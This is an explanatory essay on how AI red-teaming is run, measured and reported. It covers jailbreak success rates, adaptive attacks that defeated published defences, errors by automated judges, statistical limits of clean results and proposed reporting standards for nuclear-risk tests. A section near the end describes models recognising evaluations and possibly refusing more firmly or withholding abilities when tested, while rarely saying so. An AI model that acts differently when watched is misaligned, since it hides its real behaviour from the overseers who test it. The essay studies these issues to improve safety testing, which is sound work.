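Microsoft's AI red team also imitates people who mean no harm. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes more than 80 operations since 2021. The team starts from a harm that could happen in practice and works backwards to how somebody might cause it. If a chatbot gives the same harmful answer to an attacker and to an ordinary user, the team thinks the ordinary user's case is probably worse. Testers whose instructions mention only attackers could miss that case.

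The wording of those instructions matters. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found that their instructions varied in thirteen ways, including length, the time allowed and whether they defined the harm. They then took instructions from five real exercises and had an AI model rewrite them for three kinds of harm, each at three levels of detail. The same model used each of the 45 versions to produce 100 attacks, which the researchers ran against five target models.

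Among the 20,812 attacks with usable results, 21.7% of those whose instructions included examples succeeded, compared with 14.4% of those without examples. Defining the harm seemed to make attacks slightly less successful. On one well-guarded model, the success rate was 13.9% when the instructions named physical harm in general, but only about 5% when they named a particular kind. Changing the type of harm shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24 on average, almost as much as changing the target model (1.31).

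The attackers in this experiment were programs, and human testers might be less sensitive to wording. The examples and definitions also came with particular sets of instructions, so other parts of those instructions may explain some of the difference. Still, a reader who doesn't know what the testers were told can't safely compare two reports.

### Skill, time and tools

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that testers' effort matters. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, retested 12 published defences for language models. Most of the original papers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. The original tests had typically used fixed lists of known attacks, or general automated attacks run with little computing power.

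Nasr's team adapted its attacks to each defence, gave its automated methods far more computing power, and held a contest with more than 500 human participants. Attacks now succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. The defences had not changed, so the higher success rate came from better testing.

Time matters for the same reason. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time the institute's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose about 40-fold between generations of models, from minutes to several hours. That is real progress, but a team that always stopped after an hour would have found a universal jailbreak in the older model and none in the newer one, although both had one. The number of hours until the first success would have been much more informative.

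It is less clear whether people or programs make better attackers. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users of Crucible, a website with puzzles that involve tricking a language model. Users who automated at least some of their attempts at a puzzle solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked entirely by hand. People working by hand were sometimes faster, though, on puzzles that called for creativity.

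Users chose their own methods, so this was not a controlled comparison, and the more skilled users may have preferred to automate. The researchers also had to guess who was using a program, and their strongest clue was the number of requests. Part of the gap may therefore exist because persistent people solve more puzzles.

Using both automated and human testing seems sensible. Microsoft's team runs many of its attacks with software it built, but it found AI judges less reliable in specialised fields, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It has turned to human experts when neither its own staff nor a model could assess an answer.

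### The system under test

A red-teaming result applies to one version of a system on particular dates. CSET calls it a snapshot, since the developer may change the model or its filters the following week. The result also depends on which parts of the system the testers attacked. In one Microsoft operation, a model that accepted both text and images usually refused typed requests for illegal content, but often complied when the same kind of request was written in an image. A team that tested only typed requests would have reported much better results.

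A team that tests a model alone may find weaknesses that the finished product's filters would block, and miss others in the databases and services connected to the product. A report should therefore list which parts of the system were switched on during the test, including any tools the model could use.

### When two success rates can be compared

The usual summary of a red-team test is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that testers judge successful. But an "attempt" can mean a single message or a user's whole effort to solve a puzzle. On Crucible, 1.97% of individual messages succeeded, yet users eventually solved 48.79% of the puzzles they tried. Both figures are correct, so a company could report whichever suited it.

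Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, set two conditions for comparing such rates. The rates must describe comparable things, and the tests must measure those things accurately. The researchers, all at Microsoft, found that well-known studies met neither condition.

One study reported success rates of 89% for a new jailbreak and 31% for an older one. The new method collected 392 answers to each harmful request and effectively needed only one to succeed, while the older method produced a single final answer. The comparison was mostly meaningless, because even a method that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent tries.

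Chouldechova's team then tested an older Meta model without a jailbreak. They gave it 160 plain requests, 50 times each, and adjusted its settings to make the answers more varied. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study had scored 88% on the same model, though with a different judge. Much of the success credited to jailbreaks may therefore have come from repeated attempts.

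Some of those 160 requests were hardly harmful, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. Ten were meant to break OpenAI's rules on political activity, but the researchers thought one clearly did, seven were borderline and two were fine. A model that answers such requests is not necessarily unsafe.

Errors in judging whether an attack succeeded can also distort the results. Suppose half of all attacks succeed against each of two models, and an automated judge is right 80% of the time on both. If the judge tends to miss successes on one model and to see false ones on the other, it could report success rates of 46% for the first and 60% for the second. In *Agentic Security* (2026), a scoring program counted many refusals as successful attacks because they quoted the forbidden phrase. The paper estimates that common scorers of this type catch about 90% of real successes but also flag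 about 30% of harmless answers. If 20 of 1,000 attacks really worked, such a scorer would flag about 312 as successful, including 18 of the real successes, and the team would report a success rate of 31% instead of 2%.

Chouldechova's team recommends defining success before the test and reporting the judge's accuracy separately for each model. For nuclear tests, where few people can judge the answers, a report could at least state how many qualified people read each answer and how often they agreed.

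### What a clean result can show

Suppose testers make 300 attempts and none succeeds. If the true success rate were 1%, 300 independent attempts would all fail about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The testers can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than about 1%, but they cannot conclude that it is zero.

Under a shortcut that statisticians call the rule of three, the upper limit on the failure rate after *n* attempts without a failure is roughly 3/*n*. That limit is nearly 4% for the 80 or so harmless prompts in the nuclear classifier's test. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same reasoning to eight public sets of test questions. The largest has 2,100 questions, so a perfect result on it would rule out failure rates above about 0.14%.

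If an attack works once in 1,000 tries on average, an attacker who makes 1,000 independent tries has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). A model with this weakness would still pass the 300-attempt test about three times in four.

| True success rate of an attack | Chance that 300 tries find nothing | Clean tries needed to rule out this rate (95% confidence) | Chance of at least one success in 1,000 tries |
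|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 5% | about 300 | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 74% | about 3,000 | 63% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97% | about 30,000 | 10% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.7% | about 300,000 | 1% |

These limits hold only for attempts like the ones in the test. Kaur compared two popular sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. Most real users aren't attackers, so the comparison doesn't show that the test prompts are unlike real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

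### Why adaptive attackers break the arithmetic

The calculations also assume that the attempts are independent, so that the result of one gives no information about the next. Even the prompts in fixed question sets are not fully independent, because their writers often produce many versions of one idea. If 300 prompts come in groups of ten and the results within each group are slightly correlated (0.1), they provide as much information as roughly 158 independent prompts. The upper limit then rises from about 1% to about 2%.

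Skilled testers' attempts are much less independent, because they use each reply to choose the next attempt. Kaur argues that an expert who makes a hundred linked attempts has carried out one trial. Suppose the library's five testers send 2,000 messages in their week and none succeeds. If they worked separately, that is five trials, and the result is compatible with a chance of up to 45% that another such tester would succeed. Bringing that limit below 10% would take 29 separate campaigns with no successes. If the five shared notes throughout, they carried out only one trial.

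The attacker's 63% is also unreliable, because it is calculated for someone who keeps trying without learning anything. A real attacker drops what fails and develops what nearly worked. The average can also hide differences between wordings. Perhaps one wording in a thousand works every time and the other 999 never do. Repeating one of the 999 is then useless, but once somebody posts the working one online, everyone who copies it succeeds on the first try.

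Five expert campaigns can still be worth more than thousands of fixed questions. Their value depends on how much more often the team's methods succeed against an unsafe model than against an acceptable one. Kaur gives the illustrative case of a method that breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If that method fails against a model, the odds that the model is unsafe drop to a ninth of what they were. Kaur calculates that it would take about 4,400 fixed prompts to have the same effect when the aim is to distinguish a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 2,000. If the method broke 85% of acceptable models instead of 10%, one failed campaign would lower the odds by only a third.

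A team can estimate the first of these rates with a positive control, which means running the same attack on a model known to have the flaw. The library could hide a weakness in a copy of its chatbot and see whether the testers find it. If they don't, their failure to break the real chatbot is no reason to think it is secure. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never report how their testers did against them. Reporting those results would be one of the easiest improvements a standard could require.

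### Rare and severe harms

For a nuclear weapon, even a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 may be too high, depending on who is trying and how much a successful answer would help. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million, testers would need about three million independent attempts without a failure. If a qualified specialist spent five minutes judging each answer, that would take about 125 years of full-time labour, which is more than any plausible budget would cover and more than specialists with other jobs could provide.

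Researchers are looking for ways to estimate rare failures with less testing. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) uses an old statistical method to estimate the chance of a rare event from the chances of the stages leading up to it. Suppose 1 in 100 attempts gets a model to discuss a forbidden subject, and 1 in 100 of those conversations produces a useful answer. The overall rate is 1 in 10,000, but testers can measure each stage with far fewer attempts than they would need to measure that rate directly. They have to measure the second stage in conversations that passed the first, and an attacker may find a route that avoids both.

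*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) extrapolates from a small test to the scale of real use. The method works if future requests resemble those in the test. That assumption is reasonable for common misuse but poor for nuclear weapons, because the few people able to use a model's help are unlikely to write requests like those in the test.

A test of a model's knowledge also works differently from a test of its safeguards. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that finding one failure does not show how often it happens. But if a model repeatedly gives a correct answer about weapon design, and a cleared specialist confirms it, the model evidently has the knowledge, and the frequency hardly matters. A thousand useless answers would be much weaker evidence that the knowledge was missing.

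Kaur concludes that if a harm is too rare for any feasible test to rule out, people should stop asking for larger tests and rely on other evidence. For nuclear risk, that could include what was in the training data, how much the model helps people in controlled studies, and whether the developer can detect misuse after release. Red-teaming still has some use, but a test that finds nothing should carry little weight on its own.

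### Models that recognise a test

A test is also misleading if the model detects it and behaves differently as a result. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), some of them at the UK AI Security Institute, gave 12 models 746 transcripts and asked which came from tests and which from real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A score of 0.89 means that, given one transcript of each kind, the model would rate the test as more test-like about 89% of the time. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model scored highest.

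These scores also depended on the researchers' choices. Differences between the models that had produced the real-use transcripts accounted for about 11% of the variation in the ratings. Using the same questions for every model could understate a model's ability by up to 0.08.

Whether a model acts on recognising a test is harder to measure than whether it can recognise one. Models also rarely disclose that they have recognised a test. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Washington think tank IAPS, cites UK government tests in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor. Opus 4.6 disclosed this awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11% for the earlier model. Testers who search transcripts for remarks about being tested will therefore miss most cases.

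A model that detects signs of a test might refuse more firmly than usual, making its safeguards look stronger than they are. It might also withhold information, which would make a capability test understate its abilities. Nuclear tests are probably among the easiest to recognise, because hardly any real users ask a long series of blunt, expert questions about weapon design. Testers can embed some of the questions in realistic tasks and compare the answers with those from an obvious test. A large difference would be a serious finding, but a small one would be only mildly reassuring, because the model may have recognised both as tests.

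### What the technical standards cover

Officials have made the most progress on automated tests, which are the easiest to repeat. NIST had not finished its guidance on misuse when Biden's order ended, and CAISI's newer work mainly concerns automated benchmarks. When NIST asked for comments on its draft in early 2026, it acknowledged that consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluations "are only beginning to emerge". According to NIST (2026), government testers from several countries reached a preliminary consensus at a meeting in December 2025, also on automated evaluation.

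The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have a project specifically on red-teaming, numbered TS 42119-7. It belongs to a series on testing AI:

| Document | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| TS 42119-2 | Overview of testing AI, based on existing software-testing standards | Published November 2025 |
| TS 42119-7 | Red-teaming of any kind of AI system | Approved project, registered at stage 20.00 (the start of drafting) on April 15, 2025 |
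| TS 42119-8 | Assessing the quality and safety of systems that generate text, partly by red-teaming | Approved project with a working-group draft |

The scope of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7* describes the document as guidance and covers definitions, identifying risks and methods of attack, and planning and running an exercise. *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 8*, also from ISO/IEC, will also cover interpreting and documenting results, where much of the confusion about success rates arises. Singapore proposed Part 8, according to SmartCitiesWorld's *Singapore puts forward standard for testing GenAI systems*. Guidance written for every kind of AI is unlikely to specify who is qualified to judge an answer about plutonium.

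The European standard ETSI EN 304 223 calls for security testing before an AI system is released and encourages using independent testers, according to HackerOne's *Europe's New AI Security Standard*. HackerOne sells such testing, so it has an interest in reading the standard broadly.

Companies have also published their own frameworks. Microsoft's describes each test by the system, the person imitated, the techniques, the weakness and the resulting harm. These five headings record a single finding clearly, but they leave out how many attempts failed and how often the judge was wrong. Bullwinkel's team leaves open how far red-teaming should be standardised and warns that individual frameworks are "often overly restrictive".

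### Whether to standardise now

Kaur argues for acting before a disaster makes it unavoidable, and compares AI testing with drug testing. Early drug trials were often too small to detect serious harm, and failures such as thalidomide led to the modern requirement for trials of adequate size. Acting soon also matters legally, because the EU already requires adversarial testing but companies have no agreed red-teaming standard to follow.

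A standard could lock in test methods that don't work. Most of the 12 defences that Nasr's team retested had done very well on the kinds of test that were normal when the defences were published. If a law had adopted those tests, developers could have complied while using weak safeguards, and would have had little reason to look further. International committees work slowly, and developers have released several generations of models since the ISO/IEC project began.

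This objection is convincing for attack methods but much less so for reporting. A list of jailbreaks may be out of date in months, but it will always be true that a system can withstand 300 attempts and still have a 1% failure rate. A standard could therefore require testers to define a trial and a success beforehand, count separate campaigns honestly, measure the judge's errors and use a positive control. It should let them choose their attacks but require that those attacks adapt to the safeguards.

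A minimum testing time is harder to set, because the hours needed to break a model have grown so quickly that a fixed number would soon be too low. It would be better to base the minimum on how long the previous model took to break, for instance by requiring at least three times as long.

### What to report when the details are secret

Even when nuclear testers have to keep their questions and the model's answers secret, they can describe how they worked. Feffer and colleagues suggest that testers who must withhold their exact instructions should describe them under the thirteen headings from the review. A nuclear report could follow the same principle, with one version for the public and another for readers with clearances:

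| | Public version | Cleared version |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Name, version, test dates, safeguards switched on or off | Full settings |
| Attacker | General type, such as an amateur or a state programme | Detailed scenario |
| Testers | Number, fields of expertise, hours, whether they worked separately | Names and clearances |
| Judging | Number of judges, how often they agreed | The answers and the reasons for each verdict |
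| Positive control | Whether the testers found the known weakness | What the weakness was |
| Result | Number of independent trials, number of successes, upper limit on the success rate | Every successful attack |
| Follow-up | Whether the developer made changes and somebody tested again | The changes |

The number of successes is the hardest item to publish. If the NNSA announced that a particular model had given three useful answers about weapon design, it would tell foreign spies which model to steal. Officials may have good reason to withhold that number. But if they publish only reassuring results, people will soon infer that a missing number is a worrying one. Officials should decide before each test which results they will release, and keep to that decision whatever they find.

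Somebody outside the testing team also needs to check that the public version is fair. The Energy Department's inspector general or congressional staff with the right clearances could do this. They could compare it with the full version, without repeating the test, to confirm that it doesn't leave out a failed control or a test campaign with embarrassing results.

A statement that "experts found no significant nuclear risk" would not meet this standard, because it omits how much testing was done and how much doubt remains. A better but far less reassuring statement might read: "Five specialists each worked separately for 80 hours on the version without safeguards. None obtained an answer that two judges with security clearances considered useful. With 95% confidence, the chance that another such specialist would succeed is below about 45%."
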